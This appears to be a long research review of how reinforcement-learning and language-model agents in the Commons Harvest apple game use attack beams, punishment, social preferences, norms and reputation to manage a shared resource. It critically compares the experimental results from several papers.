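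The armed agent has its territory nearly to itself, so it values a one-apple patch there at up to 12 apples instead of one. Perolat and colleagues compare this to some lobster fishers' defense of their territories. But in this experiment, exclusion protected only the armed agent's part of the orchard. The other eleven agents didn't learn to harvest sustainably, even though they trained entirely alongside an agent that attacked intruders.

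In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and the walls varied between maps. Three maps had apples in the same places. One divided the apples into regions with a single entrance each, one gave each region two extra entrances, and one had no interior walls. A fourth map had single entrances, but its apples were closer together in one corner, so they grew back faster there.

Harvests were more unequal on maps where one agent could easily keep others out. Agents had the beam on every map, so the inequality also depended on having a place that an agent could defend. The first agent to learn to hold a region could take most of the apples for a long time.

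How long this advantage lasted depended on the map. The researchers identified the most successful agent in the first 1,000 episodes of each run and tracked its later harvests. The other agents eventually caught up on the plain single-entrance map, but never did on the map with the rich corner. An early lead didn't last where regions had extra entrances or no walls.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version of the Melting Pot collection, also reports that agents on its single-entrance map learn to harvest sustainably more easily if they first learn to keep others out. Agents could in principle take turns harvesting instead, but the paper reports no case of them learning to do so on their own.

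### Who gains from the attacks

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows how the payoff from each of two choices changes with the number of other players who make each choice. Perolat and colleagues used one to compare taggers, whose policy includes firing the beam, with non-taggers, whose policy doesn't. They ran the game with different numbers of taggers and non-taggers and recorded the average harvest of each type.

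After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers did better than non-taggers in every mix. Tagging is therefore the dominant choice, and in the Nash equilibrium all twelve agents tag. But the group as a whole harvests most when five agents tag and seven do not. Some attacking helps the group, but self-interest leads to more of it than is best for the group.

Here, an agent that leaves the attacking to others comes out behind, which is the opposite of what we would expect from second-order free riding. If attacks mainly protected the shared stock, such an agent could come out ahead. An attacker must therefore gain something that the other agents don't, such as the apples its target leaves behind or control of a territory.

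The diagram also suggests that agents that never attack benefit somewhat from those that do. When there are more than five non-taggers, replacing a tagger with another non-tagger lowers the harvest of the existing non-taggers, even though fewer agents can then hit them. This is probably because each tagger keeps some harvesters out of play. The same replacement raises the harvest of the remaining taggers, perhaps because they face one fewer opponent that shoots back.

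The pattern was simpler early in training. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the harvest of each of the other agents, including the taggers.

### Whether the recovery happens again

Later experiments with self-interested agents don't always show the recovery that Perolat and colleagues found. In October 2026, *Gossip Agents* reported a partial replication that served as a baseline for agents with reputations. Ten independent deep Q-learners with time-out beams played a reconstruction of the game. Their average harvest peaked near 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. If the agents harvested steadily until the orchard died, a score of 260 would mean it died around step 520.

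These figures are averages over ten runs. Training continued for at least 5,000 episodes, far past the point where the 2017 agents began to recover, so the agents probably didn't just need more time. They also spent longer in time-outs than the agents with reputations did, yet their orchard did worse, so attacks alone were evidently not enough.

This could be because the newer agents see only five squares in each direction, while the 2017 agents see 20 squares ahead. A shorter view gives an agent fewer chances to spot a rival and hit it, and if hits are too rare, the remaining harvesters still eat faster than the orchard can regrow. The newer result suggests that the recovery depends on the details of the game, but it doesn't refute the 2017 finding.

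Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found little sign of recovery in *SocialJax*, a faster set of test worlds based mainly on Melting Pot. They trained agents on three Commons Harvest maps with PPO, which adjusts an agent's policy directly. Some agents earned points only for their own apples, while others received the whole group's reward.

| Map | Return, own reward | Return, shared reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, shared reward |
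|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.91 | 23.68 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 | 1.71 | 17.57 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 | 1.42 | 17.75 |

Agents that learned from their own rewards left almost no apples, even on maps with rooms they could have defended. The 2017 results gave reason to expect the single-entrance map to do much better than the open one. One possible reason for the difference is slower regrowth. If *SocialJax* keeps Melting Pot's regrowth rates, the patches recover far less during a time-out than they did in 2017. Another possible reason is that all agents in the main training runs shared one neural network, which may have made it harder for one of them to become a guard.

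The same experiments included Schelling diagrams, but these compared over-harvesters with restrained agents. On the open map, a single over-harvester severely reduced everyone else's harvest because it ate the last apples in patches. On the map with single-entrance rooms, it took more than one to do this much damage. A lone over-harvester that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other, so walls can protect part of a stock even when no agent guards it.

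More fighting doesn't guarantee a recovery either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) found that one type of agent collapsed into beam fights during longer training on Commons Harvest, even though its rewards included social preferences.

### Whether the attacks were punishment

The 2017 attacks are hard to interpret as punishment for over-harvesting. Each agent sees all the others in the same red and has no memory of what it saw earlier. If an agent strips a patch and walks ten squares away, the others can't tell that it was responsible. At most, they could attack whichever agent is standing near a bare patch, which might be the wrong one.

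The timing of the attacks also fits competition better than punishment. Punishment for over-harvesting should be most common around patches that are about to die. The agents started attacking when apples were scarce, but they later attacked even when apples were plentiful and eating one more did little harm to the stock.

Agents would also have had little reason to attack just to save a nearly bare patch, because an attacker's share of the future harvest is worth only about as much as what the attacker gives up by attacking. The attacker gets the apples a removed rival leaves behind sooner, so a learning agent is more likely to connect them with firing the beam.

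None of this rules out deterrence. If most hits landed on agents near stripped patches, the agents could have learned over thousands of episodes to leave the last apples in a patch alone. Researchers could test this by switching off the beam after training. Agents that had learned restraint would keep leaving the last apples for a while, but if the orchard had depended on removing agents, it would start to shrink right away. The 2017 control doesn't test this, because its agents trained without the beam from the start.

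Another useful control would have the game itself time agents out at random, as often as the attackers did. If the orchard survived equally well, removal alone would explain the recovery, and it wouldn't matter which agents the attackers hit.

None of the four measures tracks who hit whom, so researchers would need to record more to show that attacks depend on what the target did. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a suitable statistic for language-model agents that contribute to a common pot. It estimates how the punishment an agent receives changes with that agent's contribution. In an orchard, the equivalent would be how the number of hits an agent receives changes with the number of last apples it has eaten, among agents equally close to the attacker and with the same number of apples around them.

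*Gossip Agents* comes close to measuring whether agents aim at over-harvesters. It reports punishment accuracy, the share of hits that land on agents with a bad reputation. An agent's reputation suffers if others see it eat one of the last two apples in view, stand where no apples remain, or fire at an agent in good standing. Accuracy was lowest among the self-interested agents that had no access to reputations. This suggests that they didn't aim at over-harvesters, but the measure needs a baseline, because random fire would be 60% accurate if 60% of agents had a bad reputation.

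Even well-aimed attacks might not change the target's behavior. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) uses agents that check for this and punish a target less often if earlier punishment didn't reduce its defections. The equivalent check in the apple game is the earlier comparison between agents returning from a time-out and agents that nobody hit.

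## Agents given social preferences, norms or reputations

The 2017 agents earned reward only from apples, so they had no more reason to hit an over-harvester than any other rival at the same trees. Later experiments gave agents a reason to pick particular targets by changing what the agents were rewarded for or what they could see. For example, some agents were given a dislike of earning less than others, and some could see a public record of each agent's conduct.

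### Agents that dislike being behind

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. In a group of N agents, agent i tries to maximise

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

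Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and both sums run over all the other agents j. The first sum measures how far the agent is behind those who have more, and the second how far it is ahead of those who have less. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, so a point of envy weighs a hundred times as much as a point of guilt.

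Agents in a grid world rarely eat on the same step, so comparing their rewards step by step would make little sense. The researchers instead compared running totals in which rewards count for less as they age, and let every agent see everyone's total.

Their main test for attacks was Harvest, a five-agent version of the apple game. As in HarvestPatch, a hit takes 50 points from the target and one from the attacker.

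Suppose four agents have running totals of 2 and the fifth has 10. Each of the four loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 points to envy at every step. If one of them fines the leader, the leader's total falls to −40 and the attacker's falls to 1. The attacker is now one point behind the other three, so it loses 3.75 points to envy. It is also 41 points ahead of the leader, so it loses about 0.5 points to guilt. With the one-point fee, it loses about 5.3 points on that step instead of 10. A selfish agent that fined the leader would lose only the fee.

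Envy can work against over-harvesting because an agent that strips a patch soon gets ahead of those who hold back. The damage to the orchard takes much longer to reduce anyone's harvest, and learning agents are bad at connecting an act with a distant consequence. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, effective policing no longer developed.

Selfish agents in this game failed to manage the orchard. Guilt helped a little when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

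Because fines don't remove agents from the commons, this is better evidence of deterrence than the 2017 experiments provided. But the agents may not have learned to restrain their harvesting. Hughes and colleagues suggest that keeping away from the policing agent may have been enough to spare apples.

The groups with envious agents ate many more apples, but Hughes and colleagues report that these groups lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Each hit destroys 51 points, so a group that gains 200 apples from better harvesting is worse off after four hits.

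The researchers didn't measure who got fined, but they give two reasons why defectors might be fined most. Other agents may escape fines by cooperating, and policing agents may avoid firing at one another for fear of retaliation. The researchers' mathematical explanation assumes that defectors were fined most.

Envious agents react to a neighbour's wealth, whatever its source. In another game from the same paper, two agents sit in separate rooms, and one starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent can press a button that destroys all the apples its neighbour hasn't yet collected, but it gains nothing by doing so. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but envious agents did, even though the neighbour had done nothing wrong. An envious agent in an orchard would presumably also fine an agent that got rich by tending a good patch carefully.

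Envy didn't help in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Fines can discourage agents from eating apples, but they don't directly encourage cleaning. Guilt worked well there without large losses to fines, but only when a large share of the group had it.

### Preferences that favour restraint over attack

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* gave the agents in HarvestPatch, where apples grow in separate patches, a different preference. Each agent has a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others, called its social value orientation. The actual division is an angle:

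angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An angle of 0° means the agent gets all the reward, 45° means it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° means the others get all of it. The agent maximises its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the actual angle and its target.

An agent with a target of 75° prefers the others to average about 3.7 points for each point of its own. Fining one of its four companions lowers their average by 12.5 points, which usually moves the ratio away from the target. So agents with high targets have a reason to leave apples for others and, unlike envious agents, a reason not to fire.

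At first, selfish agents fined one another so often that their total reward was negative. They soon learned to stop, which fits the earlier point that a fine doesn't free up any apples for the attacker, but they still couldn't consistently keep the patches alive.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

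| Population | Target angle | Total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same target | 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| Same target | 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| Same target | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Varied targets | 15° on average | 553 | 0.90 |
| Varied targets | 30° on average | 659 | 0.94 |
| Varied targets | 45° on average | 764 | 0.95 |
| Varied targets | 60° on average | 861 | 0.91 |
| Varied targets | 75° on average | 1,168 | 0.76 |

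The pure altruists had by far the highest total, but a few of them ate most of the apples while the rest held back. The varied population with an average of 75° reached about three quarters of that total and shared it much more evenly.

The researchers then watched one such varied population for 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets ate fewer of the last apples in patches and stayed farther from other agents, so fewer agents harvested the same patch. Both habits protect the stock without any attack. The paper doesn't report who was fined, or whether agents still used fines much by then, so it offers no evidence that punishment contributed to the higher returns.

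### A pointless rule that improves enforcement

Neither of these preferences refers to over-harvesting. Designers can instead define an offence directly and reward agents for punishing it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in a foraging game with eight agents and 24 colours of berry (*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, 2020).

Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, it gets only 1 point for each further berry. This delay makes it very hard for agents to learn which colour is poisonous. Berries grow back quickly, so there is no stock to protect. The experiment therefore shows how learners come to enforce a rule, but not whether enforcement can save a shared resource.

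The researchers compared three versions of the game. The first has no rule. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marks an agent, and the others see it in a different colour until one of them hits it. In the third, eating a harmless berry of one colour also marks the agent. This is the "silly rule", since obeying it benefits nobody.

| Target of the hit | Attacker | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
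| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The attacker always loses 20 points, but it gains the 35 points that a marked target loses. This removes the problem of second-order free riding, because an agent that leaves enforcement to others misses a net gain of 15 points. Eating a forbidden berry gains at most 4 points, so the 35-point penalty makes it not worthwhile once the chance of a hit exceeds 4/35, or about 11%.

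The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, which only loses points. They then got better at hitting marked ones. They started eating fewer forbidden berries only after that, because the rule didn't deter them until other agents enforced it. In the version without a rule, they never learned to avoid the poison.

With the silly rule, agents at first broke the rules more often and were hit more often, because two colours were forbidden instead of one. But violations and hits later fell faster than under the single rule, and to a lower level. The agents also spent less time poisoned.

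Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. An agent has to learn to recognise a marked agent, approach it and aim, and it can learn this equally well on an agent that ate a harmless berry, because the mark looks the same. When there are more offenders early on, agents get more practice at punishing, and more of them learn what happens to offenders. Enforcement was also more stable with the silly rule. Some populations with only the useful rule went back to hitting unmarked agents, but none with the silly rule did.

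Punishing someone under the extra, silly rule for eating a harmless berry prevents no harm in itself, and even a correctly aimed hit destroys 20 points. The rule raised total reward only in the middle of training, most clearly in the third and fourth of ten equal periods. The advantage tended to be larger with more agents, more berry colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though it didn't rise steadily with any of these.

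Most hits eventually fell on offenders, but the game marked offenders and rewarded agents for hitting them. To do the same in an orchard, a designer would have to mark every agent that ate a patch's last apple.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left it to the agents to work out what counts as an offence. The method has four steps:

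1. Whenever an agent is able to hit another agent in range, the game records what the potential attacker saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval.
2. Every agent receives these records for the whole group.
3. Each agent uses them to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from a single view of the scene how likely the group is to disapprove.
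4. An agent that hits another gets a bonus if its classifier put that likelihood at 50% or more, and a penalty if it was lower. Holding fire brings neither.

In most of the experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus. In one game, the bonus was 0.2 points and the penalty 0.4, while a berry was worth 1 or 2 points.

The records don't include a reason for firing. Early in training, agents fire at random or because they are competing for food. But if they happen to hit one kind of agent slightly more often, the classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus strengthens it. Agents of that kind then have a growing reason to change their behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

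#### Two games about shared work

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any berry in another colour. The more common a colour is, the faster it grows, so the group does best if it plants mostly one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Replanting takes time, so an agent can earn more by eating and leaving the planting to others.

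The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one kind. In both games an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and can turn grey if it only eats, so others can usually recognise a free rider on sight. Defectors in both games avoid work rather than over-harvest.

One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps removes it for another 25 and takes 10 points from it.

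#### Better aim without more hits

Agents with classifiers earned more in both games than agents without them, even after subtracting what they lost to hits. They were also more likely to settle on one colour of berry or one kind of pollution. The number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from how the agents used their hits.

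Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how likely agents of each colour were to be hit in Allelopathic Harvest. With classifiers, the difference between grey agents and those planting the dominant colour was larger, as was the difference between agents planting the second most common colour and those planting the dominant one. Of the experiments with added preferences or norms, this is the most direct evidence that agents were attacked because of what they had done.

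It also fits the earlier condition for deterrence, (p − q)L > g. Suppose a group has eight free riders and eight planters, and attackers hit eight different agents. If they hit four of each, both kinds have a 50% chance of being hit, so the attacks give no reason to plant. If they hit seven free riders and one planter, the chances are 87.5% and 12.5%, so the same number of hits creates a strong reason to plant.

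Better-aimed punishment could also help without deterring anyone, because freezing a planter stops it from planting, while freezing a free rider only stops it from eating for a while. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from deterrence.

#### Norms that nobody prefers

In some runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the group settled on blue berries, although every agent would have earned more with red or green. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and hit those that don't plant, the classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved, and agents hit those that try another colour. This is a learned example of the theoretical result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

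The researchers normally stopped training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, returns rose sharply at first and then fell. They suggest that a classifier may stop recognising an offence once agents no longer commit it, or may learn from stray hits on cooperative agents. In the same game, agents that learned only from hits they saw themselves did better than agents without classifiers but worse than agents with public records. Making the bonus and the penalty equal, at 0.9 points each, lowered returns slightly.

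The classifier uses a single view, so it can only learn to recognise offences that leave a visible trace. This is a serious limitation in the apple game, because an agent that has just eaten a last apple soon looks like any other. The method would probably need a marker for recent over-harvesting, or a classifier that uses the steps leading up to a hit.

### Punishing on one's own behalf or for others

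*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of punishment. In direct punishment, an agent punishes the partner it has just interacted with. In third-party punishment, it punishes an agent for how that agent acted in an interaction with someone else. The researchers trained learning agents with each kind and with both, and varied whether agents had reputations and could choose their partners.

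Third-party punishment eventually led to more cooperation than direct punishment did. Using both led to the most cooperation, and in the fewest episodes. But populations with direct punishment earned significantly more reward. This can happen because punishment reduces the reward of both the punisher and the target, so the extra cooperation can add less reward than the punishment removes. The envious agents in Harvest likewise saved apples but lost much of the gain to fines.

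Partner choice can give agents a selfish reason to punish, because an agent that punishes defectors may gain a good reputation, and others may then prefer it as a partner. But Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that competition for partners can also encourage antisocial punishment, since an agent can become more attractive by harming a cooperative rival. Whether an agent attacks such a rival should depend on how much the attack would hurt its own reputation. Agents in the apple game don't choose partners, so an agent that guards a patch doesn't gain this benefit.

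Dasgupta and Musolesi criticise earlier work for leaving out both antisocial punishment and second-order free riding. One example is *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022), which studies how sanctions lead learning agents to divide different kinds of work among themselves. They say its agents have to punish according to a fixed table of which behaviour deserves a sanction. Such a model can show how reliable punishment affects the division of labour, but not whether agents would choose to punish or would pick the right targets.

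A milder version of this objection applies to the other experiments. Their agents are free not to fire, but the designers supplied the envy, bounty or bonus that makes firing worthwhile. A single envious agent in Harvest loses reward with every hit, while its four selfish companions also benefit from the orchard it protects. If agents could drop their envy whenever it lowered their harvest, they might stop policing. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether evolving agents would develop inequity aversion.

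### Reputation as a substitute for attack

A bad reputation could discourage over-harvesting even if no agent fires a beam. *Gossip Agents*, the October 2026 paper whose self-interested agents depleted their orchard, tested this with ten agents in the apple game. Agents form opinions of one another, scored from −1 to 1. Opinions of an agent worsen after it commits the offences described earlier, and improve when it stands next to one of the last two apples in view without taking it. Agents within a certain distance of each other average their opinions, which is the "gossip" in the title.

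Each agent sees another in yellow if its opinion of that agent is neutral or good and in red if it is bad, so it can choose whom to hit. At every step, each agent also receives its own reputation as a reward, on top of the reward for eating apples. It gets nothing extra for hitting an agent with a bad reputation.

| | No reputation | Own observations only | Gossip within 5 squares | Opinions shared by all |
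|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | About 50 | Above 110 | Above 110 | Above 110, the highest |
| Sustainability | Lowest | Higher, but varies widely between runs | Higher still | Highest |
| Time spent in time-outs | Most | Less | Less | Slightly more than with the other two reputation systems |
| Share of hits on agents with bad reputations | Lowest | Higher | About the same as with own observations | Highest |

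Reputation more than doubled the harvest, and the removal effect can't explain this, since more harvesters were in play.

Sharing opinions with everyone made rewards less equal. One possible explanation in the paper is that every agent can then recognise those with bad reputations, who may be timed out repeatedly and have little chance to recover their standing. Gossip among neighbours kept most of the gain in sustainability without making rewards less equal.

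The size of the reputation reward makes these results less surprising. If an episode lasts about 1,000 steps, an agent that collects 110 apples earns 0.11 points per step from eating, while its reputation can add as much as one point per step. Raising its reputation by 0.11 throughout the episode would therefore earn it as many points as its entire harvest. The system works more as a large direct reward for leaving the last apples alone than as a source of information about other agents.

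The experiment also doesn't show how much the attacks still contributed, because all the agents kept their beams and no condition had reputations without beams. Better-aimed hits may have added some deterrence. The accuracy figures don't show whether they did, because an agent can get a bad reputation just for standing where no apples remain, so some of the hits counted as accurate may have landed on agents that had depleted nothing.

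In an earlier project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski rebuilt the 2017 game for ten agents and let each agent see the others' reputations. An agent's reputation fell when it hit another agent or ate an apple, especially an isolated one, and rose when it passed an apple without eating it. The researchers deliberately left the rewards unchanged, with no bonus for a good reputation, because they thought it unrealistic to solve real commons problems by changing what people want.

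One study compared agents with attack beams and reputations, agents with beams only, and agents with neither. Reputation slightly reduced the number of hits but had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality. It wasn't clear that attackers hit the greedier agents more often. These comparisons may rest on a single training run each, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

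Dougherty and colleagues suspect that their agents behaved too similarly for reputations to be very informative. The incentives were probably also too weak, because removing any neighbour at the same tree, greedy or not, leaves an agent more apples. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a similar failure in the simpler repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents with access to a central reputation system still didn't learn to cooperate.

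## Tests with planted over-harvesting bots

When agents learn to harvest and to attack at the same time, it is hard to tell whether the change in harvesting or the change in attacking preserved the apples. An experimenter can hold harvesting constant in some agents by planting bots that over-harvest whatever happens to them, then watching whether the other agents stop them. Attacking these bots helps the stock only if it keeps them away from the apples.

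### Greedy visitors in Melting Pot

The best-known tests of this kind are in the Melting Pot collection. Researchers train a population of agents on a map for as long as they like, then put some of these agents into a game with unfamiliar bots. Neither the agents nor the bots learn during the test. The score is the average harvest of the tested agents, excluding the bots.

Four of the tests use the open Commons Harvest map, which has no rooms to defend, and bots that harvest unsustainably. The first two come from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* and the other two from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

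| Edition | Tested agents | Bots | Do the bots fire? | Chance that a random hit lands on a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 | 2 | Often | 13% |
| 2021 | 10 | 6 | Often | 40% |
| 2022 | 5 | 2 | Often | 33% |
| 2022 | 5 | 2 | Never | 33% |

The last column assumes that a tested agent hits one of the other players at random.

The designers trained these bots instead of writing rules for them. In the 2022 edition, the bots that fire earned reward only from apples, but they trained alongside others that got a bonus for firing, and they became quick to hit anyone nearby and good at dodging. The bots that never fire lost points in training whenever they used the beam, but they otherwise harvest much like any self-interested learner on this map.

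The designers describe the same solution for all four tests, in which the tested agents harvest sustainably and hit any bot that comes too close to a patch. This is closer to exclusion than to punishment, because the agents hit a bot for where it is rather than for what it has eaten. It may not take many hits, since a bot that has learned to dodge might avoid a patch with an armed agent beside it and strip another patch instead.

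The tested agents can't fire at everyone who approaches, or they would keep one another from eating. With five tested agents and two bots, two thirds of an agent's random hits would land on other tested agents, who would lose harvesting time even if they had been sparing the last apples. The solution therefore depends on identifying the bots.

Keeping over-harvesters away from the apples is easier on the map called Commons Harvest: Closed, where apples grow in rooms with one entrance. An agent inside can fire at anyone who comes down the corridor and doesn't need to know how the intruder harvests. Two of the 2022 tests on this map use greedy bots that never fire. In one of them, two tested agents each start inside a room and only need to notice intruders in time. The other two tests use bots that fire but harvest sustainably once they control a room. Attacking those bots protects the tested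 agents' income but does little to conserve the apples.

In a third version, Commons Harvest: Partnership, each apple-growing region has two entrances, so it takes two agents to guard it. An agent that has been hit reappears outside the region and has to return through a corridor where a guard can hit it again, so one hit may keep it out for much longer than the time-out.

Some of the Partnership tests needed bots that would be good partners, but the designers knew from earlier work that agents rarely learned to trust each other, so they penalised the bots in training for crossing the middle of the region. Each bot then treated its half as a walled territory, guarded its own entrance and harvested sustainably. Even these bots show restraint because of exclusion, since each has half a region more or less to itself.

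### How trained agents scored

A raw harvest is hard to interpret, so researchers usually rescale it:

score = (agents' harvest − random agents' harvest) / (exploiters' harvest − random agents' harvest)

An exploiter is a self-interested agent that trains directly against the bots in the test. If random agents collected 10 apples each and exploiters collected 30, a score of 1.63 would mean about 43 apples.

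The highest score in the comparison below comes from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent would have expected on average. In a game with two players, their method trains an agent on

own advantage + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage)

where β sets the weight of the second term, γ is the discount factor, and older advantages count for less. Suppose βγ is 1 and the agent's past advantages add up to 3. An action with an advantage of 2 for the other agent then adds 6 to the total, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. If the past advantages add up to −3, the same favour subtracts 6, while an action that sets the other agent back by 2 adds 6. The agent learns to help when things have gone well for it and to do harm when they haven't. In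 the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced something close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

This could in principle teach agents to retaliate against over-harvesters. But with several players, the method sums the second term over all the others, and the agent's own past advantages are the same for each of them. After a run of bad results, harming any other agent therefore becomes more attractive, even one that spared the patch. The agents can single out the over-harvester only from what they see, and their networks can look back only 30 steps.

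Duque and colleagues ran both 2022 tests on the open map. They compared their agents with PPO agents and with ACB, a standard learning method that Melting Pot uses as a baseline.

| Agents | Bots that fire | Bots that never fire | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO, own reward | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO, group's reward | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| ACB, own reward | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
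| ACB, group's reward | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Exploiters | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Advantage Alignment did best by a wide margin, though the margin may be somewhat inflated because Duque and colleagues tested the best agent from ten training runs, while *Melting Pot 2.0* averages its baselines over three. The scale is also imprecise, since exploiters should score exactly 1 by definition but score less here. Each test has its own scale, so the table doesn't show that agents collected more apples when the bots fired.

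As the 2021 paper points out, exploiters do badly on the open map because they are selfish. They strip patches alongside the bots, so a group can score above 1 just by holding back more than they do.

Sharing rewards had no consistent effect. PPO agents did much worse when they trained on the whole group's reward, although the same change had multiplied harvests in *SocialJax*, where no bots were present. The PPO agents may have done worse because they had only met restrained partners in training and so left apples that the greedy bots then ate. But that doesn't explain why ACB agents did slightly better with the group's reward.

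None of these scores measures whether the agents attacked the bots. In frames from the test games, the Advantage Alignment agents keep more patches alive for longer than the PPO agents do. They could have done this by driving the bots off or by eating less themselves.

The bots' own harvest would help to distinguish these explanations. The bots should collect fewer apples than they do among greedy agents if the tested agents kept them off the patches, and more if the tested agents only held back, because more apples would be left. The 2021 paper reports the bots' harvest for some tests, but not for those in which the tested agents outnumber the bots, which include both of its tests with bots on the open map.

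The test procedure also puts groups that rely on a few guards at a disadvantage. *Melting Pot 2.0* draws each tested agent at random from the trained population and can draw the same agent more than once. If only one of seven trained agents had learned to guard patches, 46% of games with five tested agents would have no guard. A population whose enforcement depended on one member could therefore manage its orchard well in training and still fail the test.

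### Language-model agents with a beam

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put language-model agents into Commons Harvest and counted attacks directly. GPT-4 chose the agents' actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of the other work, such as planning and reflecting on past events. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. For example, the Claude Opus 5.5 agents in *OpenSocialJax* waited for apples to regrow when grouped only with others of the same kind.

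A program described the game to the agents in sentences, such as that an apple had grown at a certain position or that a named agent had taken one. In each round, an agent could go somewhere, explore, stay put or immobilise another player. A player that was hit left the game for five steps, then reappeared at a random place in the starting area. Each version of the game had ten runs, which ended after about 100 rounds or when no apples were left.

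The description of the world given to the agents, shown in the appendices, explains how apples regrow and that empty sites with no apples nearby disappear, but it doesn't mention the beam. The agents apparently had to guess from the action's name what it did and how long its effect would last.

A five-step time-out deters little and gives the trees hardly any time to recover. At the usual Commons Harvest rates, a patch with one apple grows only 0.06 new apples in that time. The walk back from the starting area lengthens the absence, and richer patches recover faster, but attackers would still need to land many hits to make a difference.

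#### Instructions to cooperate

The first experiments had three agents, six trees and no bots. Some groups got no personality instructions, some got instructions to be cooperative, and others to be selfish. The cooperative and selfish instructions each came in two versions, with and without a definition of how such an agent behaves in this game.

The groups without a personality earned the most per agent, followed by the selfish groups. The cooperative groups earned the least and attacked the least. Selfish agents with a definition attacked much less and spent more time exploring than those without one, which Mosquera and colleagues couldn't explain.

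They conclude that the models took cooperation to mean not attacking, and that this was the main reason the cooperative agents earned so little. The attack counts support the first claim, but the second is doubtful. The reward is an average over all three agents, so an attack that only moves apples from the target to the attacker doesn't change it. Attacks could raise the average by protecting the trees, but a five-step time-out protects them very little.

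The cooperative agents may only have eaten more slowly. They did so in a harder version with a single tree, where their rewards rose more slowly and the tree lasted slightly longer, but their final reward was not clearly higher. Running the same instructions in a game without the beam would show how much of the difference depends on attacks.

Restraint mattered most with a tree's last apple, and the instructions made little difference there. When the last apple was the nearest one, agents moved towards it about equally often in all five versions. This measure is imperfect because it includes last apples that the agent couldn't see. Still, agents that had read the regrowth rule and been told to cooperate seem to have been no more careful with last apples than agents told to be selfish.

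#### Two agents against two bots

Mosquera and colleagues then put two language-model agents in an orchard with two bots from *Melting Pot 2.0* that over-harvest and fire at other players. The bots made half as many moves as the agents but consistently earned more. They went straight for any apples in view, while the agents spent more time exploring and moving around.

The bots also fired almost five times as often as the agents and landed roughly twice as many hits, though the agents' shots were more than twice as likely to hit. Many of the bots' shots weren't aimed at anyone. They fired more when they could see no apples, similar to how the 2017 agents started attacking when apples were scarce.

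In half of the runs, at least one agent earned more than a bot. The agents in these runs found trees more easily than the bots did, and they tended to attack any agent or bot taking apples from the same tree. Agents competing for apples would do the same, so these attacks are not evidence that the agents singled out the bots for over-harvesting.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the agents or the bots depleted trees more often. It was the agents according to the text, but the bots according to the graph's caption. The text's conclusion that the agents sometimes held back to get later rewards makes sense only if the caption is right, so the sentence in the text is probably a mistake. Still, the result is too uncertain to count as evidence of restraint.

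### The agent labelled selfish

In the last experiment, Mosquera and colleagues told all three agents from the start that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and that his unsustainable consumption put the others at risk. They instructed Pedro to behave that way. The other two agents had no assigned personality, and 86% of their attacks were against Pedro.

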